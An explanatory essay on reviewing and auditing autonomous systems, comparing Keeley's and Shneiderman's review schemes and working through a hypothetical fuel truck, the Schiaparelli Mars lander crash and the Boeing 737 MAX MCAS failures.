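# Auditing Autonomous Systems Through Design Reviews, Routine Reviews and Reviews After Incidents

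## Three kinds of review and what they look for

An autonomous system is a machine or program that turns information into actions without a person approving each one. Examples include spacecraft that land on other planets, driverless taxis, some automatic functions on airliners, and software agents that read mail, write code and run commands for their owners. A review of such a system is a structured check against a stated question or standard. Many people call it an audit, a word that for a long time referred mostly to checking financial accounts.

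People can make this check before the machine goes into use, regularly during use, or after something goes wrong. Tom Keeley, a developer of decision-making software, distinguished these three kinds of review in 2015 in a chapter for Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume for defence policymakers. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a similar division for algorithms a year later.

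Keeley worried mainly about mass production, because identical machines run identical decision rules. A bad rule produces the same mistake in every machine whenever the same situation comes up, whereas a human driver having a bad day makes a mistake once. He compared this to a flaw in Microsoft Windows, which exposes every user. Somebody therefore has to be able to find the flaw and determine who is responsible for it.

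### Where a fault can lie

A hypothetical driverless supply truck is approaching a filling station and must either stop or drive on. Its sensor is a float in the tank. A program interprets the float's signal by converting it to litres of fuel and then to kilometres of range. A decision rule weighs that range against the distance to the next station and the urgency of the delivery. The action is an order to the steering and brakes.

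One day the truck drives past the station and runs out of fuel before it reaches the next one. At least four faults could have caused this.

- The float stuck at 60 litres when the tank held 15. Everything after the sensor worked properly, on a wrong number.
- The float was right and the list of filling stations was wrong, because a clerk had not deleted one that closed last month.
- The decision rule was bad. Its author forgot, say, that a truck with a damaged drive burns more fuel.
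- The rule was good and the code did not carry it out. The rule gave "stop", but a programming slip delayed the order until the truck had passed the entrance.

A mistake in the interpretation step can be a fault in the rule, as when an engineer specifies the wrong conversion from litres to kilometres, or in the code, as when a programmer mistypes the correct conversion.

Faults in the code are easy to overlook because people focus on the most sophisticated part of the system. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* describes a case from Oralytics, a health trial in which a learning algorithm helped to decide when an app would prompt participants. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The learning algorithm and the decision rules were working correctly, so inspecting the algorithm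 alone would not have found the fault. It was in the controller behind them, which did not wait long enough to collect everyone's backup schedule and so sent some people a blank one. The team fixed it the next business day.

The four places also matter because different people are responsible for them. Keeley wants every failure traced to a human who can be held responsible for it: whoever supplied the sensor or the information, the expert who wrote the policy (his word for the rules a machine uses to interpret information and choose actions), or the engineer who built the code around the policy.

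### Before use, after each mission, after an event

Keeley distinguishes three kinds of review in only two sentences of his chapter. He writes that an auditor might want a design review, a normal "after mission review", or a review specific to one event.

Keeley's example of a design review is validating that a sensor gave the right value to the decision process. For the truck, an engineer would pour 15 litres into the tank and see what number reaches the decision rule. A thorough engineer would also unplug the float to see whether the program detects the dead signal and handles it sensibly. This sensor-input validation checks both that the value is right and that the system detects and handles a wrong one. Keeley calls it preventative maintenance, which is narrower than what most engineers mean by a design review. Elsewhere in the chapter he describes legal and safety reviews of the policy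 and long runs in simulation, all before production. In the wider sense, a design review is any check, before the system is used or a change is released, of whether the system would behave acceptably.

A routine review takes place after every operation or at fixed intervals, whether or not anything went wrong. Reviewers work from a log, which records the system's inputs, states and actions. An engineer who reads the truck's log every Friday has a fair chance of catching the stuck float, since no tank stays at exactly 60 litres through 80 kilometres of driving. Keeley expects military commanders to also learn from these reviews whether an opponent has found a way to trick the machine, making it fail its mission without malfunctioning.

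An event-triggered review responds to a particular accident, near miss, complaint or report. The reviewer knows what happened and wants to know why, but may stop at the first cause that is enough to explain it. For example, a reviewer who finds the closed station on the list may never look at what the rule does with a damaged drive.

Shneiderman's reviews follow the same timetable but have a different concern. In *Algorithmic Accountability*, a lecture at the Alan Turing Institute, Shneiderman (2017) named planning oversight, continuous monitoring and retrospective analysis. He modelled them respectively on zoning boards, the US Federal Reserve and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the agency that investigates American transport accidents. He explained the first comparison in a radio interview the same year, Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?* A zoning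 board reviews the plans before anybody builds the house, and an inspector later checks the finished building and issues a certificate of occupancy. In the truck example, the board would check the decision rule, and the inspector would check that the code and hardware match it.

Keeley focuses mostly on what a reviewer needs to see, while Shneiderman focuses on who the reviewer is. He wants reviewers to be independent of those they review, and he admires the NTSB because Congress funds it separately from the agencies whose work it often investigates. He would give such a body the power to compel evidence, perhaps by subpoena, and have it publish its reports. He concedes that his forms of oversight need different amounts of power. The NTSB investigates and makes recommendations but does not regulate, whereas people usually see a zoning board for algorithms as regulation. His continuous monitoring,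 like that of bank supervisors, also goes further than Keeley's after-mission review because it does not wait for a mission to end. In 2017 he thought it would take a decade or more to develop such rules for different industries. In *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?*, Shneiderman (2023) still posed the idea as a question and also asked whether existing agencies, accounting firms or insurers might do the job.

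*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) develops this line of thought into a scheme for outside auditors. The auditors would look for risk assessments made before a system goes into use, an audit trail that lets analysts reconstruct failures, and compliance with the rules of the place and industry where the system operates. These three parts do not exactly match Keeley's three reviews, because compliance is a standard to meet and is not tied to a particular time.

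All of these reviews can lead to a repair, which changes the system. Falco and colleagues note that every change needs fresh verification and testing. A remedy check, a later review of whether the fix removed the unwanted behaviour, is separate from finding the fault.

### Which inputs, and how the machine combined them

A reviewer who has picked out one decision can examine it at two levels of detail. In what Keeley calls a high-level audit, the reviewer checks which inputs the system considered. He imagines an outsider asking why a weapon destroyed a building without registering the children playing beside it. The reviewer looks at the list of inputs, and anything missing from it played no part in the decision. Keeley would have software draw the list as a diagram of bubbles and arrows directly from the policy, so that nobody has to update it by hand.

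In a detailed audit, the reviewer examines how the system combined and weighted those inputs, how old and trustworthy the information was, and sometimes which earlier decisions led to this one.

Keeley uses a fuel gauge as an example. A driver checks it more often once the tank is half empty, and weighs the remaining fuel against the distance to the next station and the time of an appointment. For a machine, somebody has to put all that into numbers. Keeley suggests that the importance of fuel follows a curve, possibly an exponential one, which shifts with damage to the drive, a detour, or news about where fuel is available. He gives no figures, so the following ones are invented.

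Let R be the truck's range in kilometres and D the distance to the next station after this one. The importance of stopping for fuel is V = 100 × e^(1 − R/D), capped at 100. If the truck has exactly enough fuel to get there, R equals D and V is 100. With twice that much fuel, V is 37, and with three times as much, it is 14. The delivery has an urgency U on the same scale, and the truck stops if V is greater than U. In every row below, the gauge reads 60 litres, which gives an undamaged truck a range of 120 kilometres and a truck with a badly damaged drive a range of 30.

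| Situation | R (km) | D (km) | V | U | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy truck | 120 | 40 | 14 | 40 | drives on |
| Next station closed | 120 | 80 | 61 | 40 | stops |
| Next station closed, urgent delivery | 120 | 80 | 61 | 70 | drives on |
| Damaged drive | 30 | 40 | 100 | 40 | stops |

The same gauge reading can justify opposite actions, so a reviewer who knows only that the tank held 60 litres cannot tell whether driving on was a mistake.

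Now suppose the truck has the damaged drive, passes the station anyway and stops 10 kilometres short of the next one. In a high-level audit, the reviewer finds fuel, distance and urgency among the inputs, but not the condition of the drive. That omission is the fault, and the reviewer doesn't need to go deeper. If the condition of the drive is on the list, the high-level audit reveals no fault. In a detailed audit, the reviewer then discovers that whoever wrote the policy gave damage far too little weight, letting it reduce the range by a tenth at most. The program therefore used a range of 108 kilometres when the real range was 30, calculated a V of 18, compared it with 40 and drove on.

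Neither audit would detect a stuck float if the reviewer had only the record of that one decision. The log would contain a reading of 60 litres, the arithmetic would be correct, and the decision would look sound. To find the fault, the reviewer would need other evidence, such as earlier readings, pump receipts or a dipstick measurement of the tank.

### What a review costs, and the 30-minute claim

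Keeley argues that if audits are expensive, people will do them less often, so more faulty machines will reach the field and improvements will reach it later. If audits are too slow or take too much specialised knowledge, people will probably not do them at all. Investigators can spend months on the flight recorders of a crashed airliner, but the owner of ten thousand identical machines needs to know within hours or days whether to take them all out of service.

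He blames much of the cost on translating the policy into code. Conventionally, an expert describes the policy in a text document, a mathematician turns the text into formulas, and a software engineer turns the formulas into code. The three repeat the process until the result behaves as the expert intended. Anyone who later asks why the machine did something has to read the code or rely on a display that may leave out some of the variables. Lawyers and commanders, who have the strongest reasons to ask, often cannot read code.

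Keeley proposes that the expert draw the policy in an interactive graphical language and test it there, while software generates the code from the drawing. After a mission, the reviewer looks at the same drawing, with bars that show how much each input counted. He writes that an after-action review of critical decisions "should be possible in less than 30 minutes".

Keeley has a commercial interest in this. He is the president of Compsim, which he started in 1999, and the inventor of its product, KEEL Technology. His footnote on the graphical language cites Compsim's description of KEEL, and his only source for the 30-minute figure is another Compsim page, on auditing a KEEL policy. He reports no timed trial of reviewers working through real decisions, with or without KEEL.

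The general argument about cost is persuasive and does not depend on KEEL. The 30 minutes should count as a vendor's estimate. Even if it is accurate, it covers only reading a decision off a good record, which is a small part of most investigations. Falco and colleagues point out that accident investigators also collect witness testimony and forensic evidence and must interpret it all together. Generated code also shifts some trust to the generator. Keeley compares this to the way programmers trust a compiler, the tool that turns their code into machine instructions, and that trust seems reasonable for a mature tool. Still, a mistake in the generator would put a fault in the code of every machine that used it, and nobody would see the fault in the drawing.

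### Trained neural networks

A larger difficulty is that many autonomous systems have no policy of this kind to read. Keeley assumes that subject-matter experts write the values down as numbers and relationships between them. A neural network instead gets its numbers from training, in which a program adjusts them, often billions, until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are good enough. No expert decides how much fuel should matter at half a tank, and no single number in the network represents its importance.

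Both depths of audit are less useful when the system is a neural network that takes in a whole camera image. The reviewer can still list the inputs, but the network has in some sense considered every pixel, so the list eliminates very little. The reviewer can also print every multiplication that led to the decision, which would be a complete account of how the machine combined its inputs but almost useless to a lawyer or a field commander.

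Keeley could answer that neural networks should therefore be kept away from consequential decisions, or confined to sensing, where a network outputs "pedestrian, 30 metres" and a readable policy determines the response. Confining them to sensing does preserve part of his method. Engineers who record what passes between the parts of a system can replay a decision at that level, as the investigators of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe were able to do. But the network itself is still opaque, so a reviewer can see that it passed the label "plastic bag" to the policy when the object was a child, but not why.

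Testers can also check a system without a readable policy by running it through thousands of situations and looking at what it does. The principles Shneiderman listed in his lecture include that institutions should answer for their algorithms even where nobody can explain how the results came about, and that they should record models, data and decisions so that others can audit them. He told Science Friday in 2017 that aircraft carry flight recorders, but that there was no standard for what an algorithm should log and no good tools for finding a pattern in a million or a billion lines of logs.

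### Detecting a fault and assuring a claim

Detecting a fault means revealing one that is there. A review provides assurance when it gives good reason, at a stated confidence, to believe a stated claim about the system, such as that the truck will run dry on fewer than one trip in ten thousand. People often ask a review for assurance but get fault detection instead.

Suppose a safety panel examines the truck's policy before release and notices that the condition of the drive is missing, and the author adds it. The panel has improved the truck by finding a real fault, but it hasn't shown that the truck will not run dry, because it read only the policy. Keeley acknowledges that reviews of a policy's objectives "assume that the code is correct". This panel also didn't check the float or the list of stations, so its approval doesn't cover three of the four places where a fault can lie.

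A wider review helps, up to a point. Mathematical proof can settle a claim about one well-understood feature, such as that the truck never accelerates with its brakes on. But Falco and colleagues observe that nobody can write down every situation a highly automated system may meet, and for the rest they recommend other methods, such as stress tests. Failing a stress test reveals a problem, while passing supports a claim about similar situations, and how widely that claim applies depends on how well the testers chose the situations to test. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, writing about advanced general-purpose AI models, argue that many risks depend on context and may appear only after release. They favour reporting systems like those in healthcare and transport, which collect incidents from developers and users. These reports are good for detecting problems, but a lack of reports is weaker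 evidence, since there may have been no incidents or nobody may have reported them.

Long experience in use can support a claim with numbers, if there is enough of it and someone counts the failures honestly. How much is enough is a statistical question. Waymo's driverless taxis are the best-documented case. Where such numbers don't exist, an auditor can still state how much confidence a finding deserves. *Frontier AI auditing*, a report on outside checks of the leading AI companies, proposes grading audits for this purpose, using "AI Assurance Levels". The review by the panel that read the truck's policy would rank low on such a scale, even though it found a real fault.

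## The Schiaparelli Mars lander and a sensor reading its design could not handle

On 19 October 2016 the European Space Agency (ESA) lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars because its software mishandled a reading from a rotation sensor. Sensor-input validation, Keeley's example of a design review, could have caught the fault. ESA had sent Schiaparelli to demonstrate a landing before a larger mission planned for 2020. The descent was due to take less than six minutes, and a radio signal from Earth would have arrived too late to help, so the onboard computer made every decision.

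*ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public report of the inquiry, traces the failure second by second. Tolker-Nielsen, ESA's Inspector General, chaired the eleven-member board, which included experts from NASA, the French and German space agencies and two universities. Five members were current or former ESA staff, so the board lacked the independence that Shneiderman admires in the NTSB, but it was still highly critical of ESA's own project.

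### The descent

Schiaparelli carried an inertial measurement unit (IMU), with gyroscopes that measured how fast the lander was turning and accelerometers that measured the forces on it. The computer worked out the lander's attitude (which way it was pointing) by starting from a known direction and adding up the gyroscope readings. A radar measured the distance to the ground.

The parachute opened at 14:45:23 Universal Time, about 11 kilometres above the ground and at twice the speed of sound. As the canopy filled, the lander swung beneath it about two and a half times a second. Roughly one second after the parachute was fired, the lander's rotation about one axis passed the gyroscope's limit, which *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues, 2018) gives as 187.5 degrees per second. A gyroscope saturates above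 its limit, meaning its reading stays at the maximum however fast the craft turns.

When the IMU saturated, it set a flag, a single bit in its output. While the flag was on, the navigation software treated the lander as turning steadily at the sensor's measurement limit. The flag stayed on for about a second, but the lander was swinging back and forth during that time.

The swinging soon died down, and Schiaparelli descended normally under its parachute. The computer's estimate of its attitude was now wrong by about 165 degrees, which put the lander almost upside down. The rest followed quickly:

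- 14:46:03: the lander dropped its front heat shield, on schedule.
- 14:46:19: the radar came on and measured distances correctly. The software combined them with the wrong attitude and calculated an altitude below the ground.
- 14:46:49: the computer released the parachute and the rear cover.
- 14:46:51: the thrusters fired.
- 14:46:54: the computer shut the thrusters off, at a real altitude of about 3.7 kilometres.
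- 14:47:28: Schiaparelli hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

### How one second became 165 degrees

The software multiplied the rotation rate by time to get an angle, so at 187.5 degrees per second it added 187.5 degrees for every second that the flag stayed on.

The real movement was much smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that the lander's rotation rate rose and fell as a sine wave, 2.5 times a second, with a peak of 200 degrees per second. The lander would then swing 200 / (2π × 2.5), or about 13 degrees, to each side, and would exceed the gyroscope's limit for only about 45 milliseconds at a time. Software that used the limit as the rate for those 45 milliseconds would miss less than 0.6 degrees of rotation. The damage came from holding that value long after the real rate had dropped and reversed, since the saturation alone would have done little harm.

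The software calculated altitude by multiplying the radar's measured distance to the ground by the cosine of the angle between the beam and the vertical. That cosine is negative for any angle above 90 degrees. Eleven seconds before the parachute release, the central beam measured 4,764 metres. The table shows the altitude the software would calculate from that distance after different hold times, assuming the lander was hanging straight down and its actual swings cancelled out.

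| Time held at the limit | False rotation | Calculated altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 15 milliseconds | 2.8° | 4,758 m |
| 100 milliseconds | 18.8° | 4,511 m |
| 500 milliseconds | 93.8° | −312 m |
| 880 milliseconds | 165° | −4,602 m |

The first row matters because the project team believed the flag lasted 15 milliseconds. Tolker-Nielsen's board concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if that had been true.

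The negative altitude triggered both fatal commands. The computer was programmed to release the parachute below a certain altitude, and −4.6 kilometres is below any such threshold. It was also programmed to shut off the thrusters once the lander's energy, a combination of altitude and speed, fell low enough. With the same 165-degree error, a real altitude of 3.7 kilometres becomes about −3.6 kilometres. In Martian gravity, that gives roughly −13,000 joules of potential energy per kilogram, while the speed of the descent added only about 3,000. The total was far below zero, so the computer shut off the thrusters as soon as their control logic allowed.

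### A check that failed and was overridden

After the radar came on, the software checked whether the changes in speed and altitude derived from the radar agreed with those from the IMU. They disagreed for more than five seconds.

The designers had planned for such a disagreement only in case the radar was at fault. Since the lander could not land without its radar, they had programmed the computer to accept the radar data anyway once the time ran out. The program had no check for an error in the attitude estimate. In Tolker-Nielsen's words, the software detected the inconsistency correctly but "was instructed to mix inconsistent information".

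The lander had enough data on board to show which estimate was wrong. The radar was receiving echoes from the surface, which would have been impossible if the lander were upside down. The radar's four beams could also have given a new estimate of the tilt. Aboudan and colleagues later fitted a flat plane through the four distances and got a tilt of 20 degrees at one moment and 5 degrees ten seconds later. They had the advantage of maps showing that the ground there was very flat. But the inquiry board also thought that the radar could have provided the lander's orientation about two axes, and that a soft landing might still have been possible.

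### What the project's own reviews had missed

Before launch, the team relied on one end-to-end simulator to verify that Schiaparelli could meet its landing requirements. They used the Monte Carlo method, simulating the descent many times with random variations in conditions such as the atmosphere and the lander's mass. Some runs produced rotation rates above 150 degrees per second. The team considered this far enough below the gyroscope's limit and did not investigate what a worse combination of conditions would do. Because they did not expect the gyroscope to saturate, they did not treat saturation as a danger to design for.

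The simulator's parachute model left out the rapid changes in canopy area that occur at supersonic speed. The board found that these changes alone could explain the high rotation rates. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran its own more detailed model after the crash, a significant number of runs exceeded the limit.

The 15 milliseconds came from a failure in purchasing. The main contractor had not specified how long the flag should last, and nobody measured it when the IMU was delivered, or later tested how the unit behaved in saturation. The contractor also wrote the mathematical model of the IMU for the simulations, though the board thought the supplier should have done so. Engineers could not feed simulated motion into the real IMUs on the avionics test bench, so they used them only to check electrical connections and polarity.

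The navigation algorithm also had a sign error in how it handled saturation, which a software subcontractor had copied from the model it received. Tests after the crash showed that the error did not affect the outcome, since a large false rotation is just as harmful in either direction. Still, it was a second fault in the same few lines of logic, and the earlier checks had missed it too.

Tolker-Nielsen connects these gaps to a lack of money and time. The project was always short of funds and dropped its backup electronics partway through development. Launch opportunities for Mars come only every 26 months, and the pressure to meet one encouraged shortcuts in planning for failures.

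The board made 16 recommendations. The most useful outside Mars landings are these:

- Verify every part of a simulator, and add worst-case analysis to the random runs.
- For each phase of the flight, ask what happens if a component fails or works badly.
- Put sanity checks in the onboard software. An altitude can't be negative, for example, and can't drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second.
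- Give the software backup modes that attempt a landing with degraded data.
- Write critical parameters into supplier contracts, test them on the delivered unit, and have suppliers validate the models of their own equipment.

For the 2020 mission, the board also wanted a separate review of the guidance software and a check of the parachute model by JPL. ESA later postponed the mission, so no Mars landing has yet tested the changes.

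### How to validate a sensor input

The Schiaparelli case suggests a procedure for validating sensor input. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice for most of the steps. SACE is a method developed at the University of York for assuring such systems before they go into use.

Engineers first list every input that can affect a decision. The list must include status bits and time stamps as well as measurements. Schiaparelli's saturation flag, for example, was an input, and how long it stayed set decided the outcome.

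For each input, they then record the range, the update rate, the delay and the ways it can fail. Hawkins and colleagues require designers to consider each component's known limits and failure modes and the conditions that cause them. To find less obvious failures, they recommend HAZOP, a technique for going through the design with a set of prompt words. For autonomous systems, they suggest adding the prompts "Intermittent" and "Erroneous but Credible". A gyroscope reading stuck at 187.5 degrees per second fits the second prompt well, because the number is within the sensor's range and looks like an ordinary measurement.

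Where possible, the figures should come from measuring the delivered hardware. An engineer could have put Schiaparelli's IMU on a motorised turntable, spun it faster than its limit and timed how long its saturation flag stayed on.

The next step is fault injection, in which engineers feed bad values into the system to see how it responds. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* reports that its engineers did something similar after the crash, reproducing the lander's behaviour by simulating how the control system responded to the erroneous information. Engineers could have run that simulation before launch, but a careless version would have passed. If they had triggered saturation in the contractor's own model of the IMU, the flag would have lasted 15 milliseconds and the error would have been under three degrees. A better test varies the duration until the landing fails.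 By the arithmetic above, the calculated altitude becomes negative at just under half a second, which would have given the team a reason to ask the supplier how long the flag really lasted.

Engineers also compare each input with an independent source. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function that could push the nose down relied on a single sensor. Adding a second sensor of the same type helps if one breaks, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that identical components share the same limits and can fail together. A second gyroscope with the same limit could have saturated at the same moment as Schiaparelli's. A different type of sensor avoids this, but if the two disagree, the software needs a third source or a prediction of the reading to determine which is wrong. Hawkins and colleagues include comparisons of sensed and predicted states, and recommend that any monitor be independent of the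 parts it checks. They consider setting the monitor's limits one of the hardest parts of the job. If the limits are too tight, the monitor rejects good readings, which could also cause the loss of a lander.

Finally, engineers test the fallback, which is what the system does after it detects a bad input. Schiaparelli's fallback was to accept the radar data after a time limit. This was sensible for a brief radar problem but disastrous when the lander's estimate of its attitude was wrong. Hawkins and colleagues require a new search for hazardous failures whenever designers change a design to deal with an earlier failure. Their example of a good fallback is a passenger shuttle that slows down after losing its long-range sensors and takes its passengers to a safe place. A lander falling towards Mars can't stop and wait for help, so its fallback has to include a way to land.

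### When the simulation has the wrong physics

A bad design can still pass all of this testing if the simulation is wrong. More Monte Carlo runs make the result more precise, but if the parachute model leaves out a force, even ten thousand runs won't reveal it.

Physical tests can check a model only if they reproduce the conditions that matter. ESA (2016) described two sets of parachute tests before the landing. Engineers studied supersonic inflation with a scaled-down parachute in a wind tunnel, and used a full-size parachute to test its strength and the mortar that fired it. Neither set tested the full-size canopy with the lander at twice the speed of sound. ESA had cancelled a drop test from high altitude, but Tolker-Nielsen concludes that it would not have helped, because it was subsonic. In NASA's experience, the irregular forces on a parachute grow quickly above 1.4 times the speed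 of sound and are severe at twice the speed of sound.

The missing knowledge existed outside the team. The board judged from NASA's wind-tunnel tests and earlier flights that such violent motion was to be expected. Its members had the benefit of hindsight and knew exactly where to look, but a reviewer with a separately developed model would still have had a much better chance of noticing the problem than one who checked the team's calculations. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that design reviewers for high-risk systems may need to come from a different organisation.

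To make such doubts explicit, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer templates for safety arguments in which whoever makes a safety claim also writes down its "defeaters", the reasons it might not hold. For the claim that Schiaparelli would never turn faster than its gyroscope could measure, one defeater would be that the parachute model ignored changes in canopy area. The team would then have needed evidence to answer it. The method depends on somebody thinking of the objection, so it again helps to have reviewers with different experience.

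Fault injection is useful because it doesn't depend on the parachute model. An engineer can force the gyroscope to its limit without knowing what might turn the lander that fast. The board recommended a similar approach for the 2020 mission, in which a simple oscillating force on the parachute line, varied in strength and direction, would create stress cases for the guidance software. Such a test can show that the software survives a given disturbance, but not how likely that disturbance is.

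The longer-term remedy is a better physical model of parachute inflation. As'ad, Avery and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Validation of a Computational Framework for Supersonic Parachute Inflation*, simulated the opening of a supersonic parachute in detail and compared the results with data from a test flight. A match between the two supports using the model for similar parachutes and speeds. Applying it to a new canopy or a faster opening needs separate justification, which Hawkins and colleagues ask for whenever simulation results support a safety claim.

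### The evidence from the descent

The inquiry could find all this because Schiaparelli transmitted data as it fell. The lander was due to send the full record after touchdown, but that record was lost in the crash. During the descent it sent only a small selection, at 8 kilobits per second, to the spacecraft that had carried it to Mars. According to Aboudan and colleagues, the navigation system produced results 100 times a second, but the live data included rotation and attitude only 10 times a second and position once a second. The inquiry therefore had only about ten rotation readings from the second in which the gyroscope was saturated.

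These were enough, because the live data also included the radar distances and reports of events such as the saturation flag. The board could therefore compare the lander's real motion with the attitude its computer had calculated. It could also rule out a broken IMU. The accelerometers sat away from the lander's centre of gravity, so they also registered its rotation, and the rotation calculated from their readings closely matched the gyroscope's. Further tests showed that the IMU worked normally under high angular acceleration and sudden jolts.

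Beagle 2, an earlier Mars lander, sent no live data during its descent. Alexandrov's *Schiaparelli did more things right than it did wrong* points out that many questions about its loss therefore remain open, including whether its parachute opened on time. Tolker-Nielsen's board still thought that Schiaparelli's live data could have been better chosen, and recommended basing the choice on what the data should show about each phase of the descent.

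The board believed that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, Schiaparelli would probably have landed and nobody would have discovered the poor parachute model or the missing plausibility checks. The 2020 mission would then have flown with the same flaws, and Schiaparelli's success would have seemed to show that the design worked. But the crash data could not show whether the rest of the landing system was sound. The thrusters seemed to work, but they fired for only three seconds, and the long powered descent never took place.

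## The Boeing 737 MAX and a design review built on wrong assumptions

Two pilots fly the Boeing 737 MAX, but one of its functions, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was autonomous. It moved part of the tail in response to a single sensor, without a command from either pilot, and most of the pilots flying the aircraft had never heard of it. False sensor readings activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

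Before the aircraft went into service, Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reviewed the design of MCAS and accepted that pilots could cope with a malfunction. They reviewed MCAS again after the first crash. The FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents without a fix, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

### How a false reading pushed the nose down

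The angle of attack is the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift. The 737 MAX measures the angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose, that turn with the airflow.

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and their housings tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added MCAS to counteract this. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

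*The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the record of a hearing by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, includes Boeing's own description of MCAS. The system ran on two flight control computers, but only one was in charge during a flight, and MCAS used that computer's vane. The left computer was in charge after power-up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. MCAS never compared the readings from the aircraft's two vanes. A cockpit alert was supposed to warn pilots when the vanes disagreed, but it did not work on most of the fleet.

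Each time MCAS activated, it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second for just over nine seconds. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with a thumb switch on the control wheel, but using the switch also reset MCAS. If the vane still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. Pulling back on the control column did not stop it, because Boeing had made MCAS bypass the mechanism that cuts off nose-down movement when a pilot pulls back. To stop MCAS for good, the crew had to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's motor. They then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

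Small shortfalls in the pilot's corrections add up. If a pilot reverses 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of place after five movements. After the first crash, Boeing's engineers noted that repeated movements could eventually overpower the control column.

The NTSB described both flights in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), working from the preliminary accident reports. On the Lion Air flight, the left vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right throughout. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered every movement, but only partly for the last few.

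A different crew had encountered the same false reading on the aircraft's previous flight. That captain used the cutout switches, and when he turned them back on, the problem returned almost immediately. He switched them off again and flew to his destination. After landing, he told an engineer about speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB's list of what he reported does not include the automatic nose-down movements, although the flight recorder had captured both them and the disagreement between the vanes. This was a chance for the kind of after-mission review Keeley describes.

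### Why Boeing could use one sensor

To certify an airliner, the manufacturer lists the ways its systems can fail and classifies the severity of each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. As a rule of thumb, a major failure should occur no more than once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. The manufacturer must also show that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.

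The class therefore determines how much redundancy a system needs. One reliable sensor may be enough for a function whose failure is classed as major. If the failure would be catastrophic, the design needs a second source of information or some other protection, however reliable the first sensor is.

Boeing classified unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", even if the stabiliser moved as far as MCAS could push it. In Boeing's terms, this meant that the failure might reduce control or redundancy, or give the crew more work. Whether that classification was right depended almost entirely on the pilots, because a false activation could destroy the aircraft if they did not react promptly. The assumption that they would do so therefore determined how many sensors MCAS needed.

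According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that:

- pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure;
- doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength;
- pilots would immediately use trim, the adjustment of the stabiliser, to relieve any heavy force on the column;
- trained crews would follow the procedure they had memorised.

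Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. They also had some basis, since the earlier Lion Air crew did recover. But when Boeing tested the assumptions, it left out much of what a crew would face.

In an engineering simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the duration of an MCAS command and watched how pilots responded. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the false vane reading that could trigger such a command. On the real aircraft, a false reading also set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude displays disagreed. John Cox, an accident investigator and former airline pilot, told the House committee that a crew could face about seven simultaneous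 failures just after take-off, a situation he called "pandemonium".

Boeing had injected the fault at the system's output when it should have injected it at the sensor input. Sensor-input validation would have started with a false angle reading and let the simulator produce every consequence, including the alarms. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect the pilots' response.

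The simulator did produce one strong warning. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House committee's final report, describes a session in late 2012 in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and judged the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance indicated that pilots should recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. Boeing employees mentioned the session in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the company could find no record of telling the FAA. The project's chief engineer told the committee that he learned of it only in 2020.

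The slow reaction showed that a trained test pilot could fail even without the alarms. Boeing should have tested its assumption with more crews before relying on it, even though one case can't establish how often pilots will fail.

### A larger MCAS and an old analysis

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at fairly high speed. In March 2016, during the flight-test programme, Boeing decided to extend the function to low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. Air pushes less strongly on the tail at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing therefore raised the limit on stabiliser movement in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

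Boeing's pilots evaluated the larger version in a motion simulator and kept the hazard classification of "major". But the engineers had already finished their analysis of single and multiple failures and did not repeat it. The failure description in the hazard table still used the preliminary limits.

Boeing presented these facts to the FAA in December 2018, after the first crash. Its engineers had identified false data from a single vane as a possible failure but had not analysed it, relying on "engineering judgment". They had also judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single activation. That would be true if pilots fully reversed every movement, but it was false on the Lion Air flight. Boeing maintained that none of this broke the certification rules or its own process.

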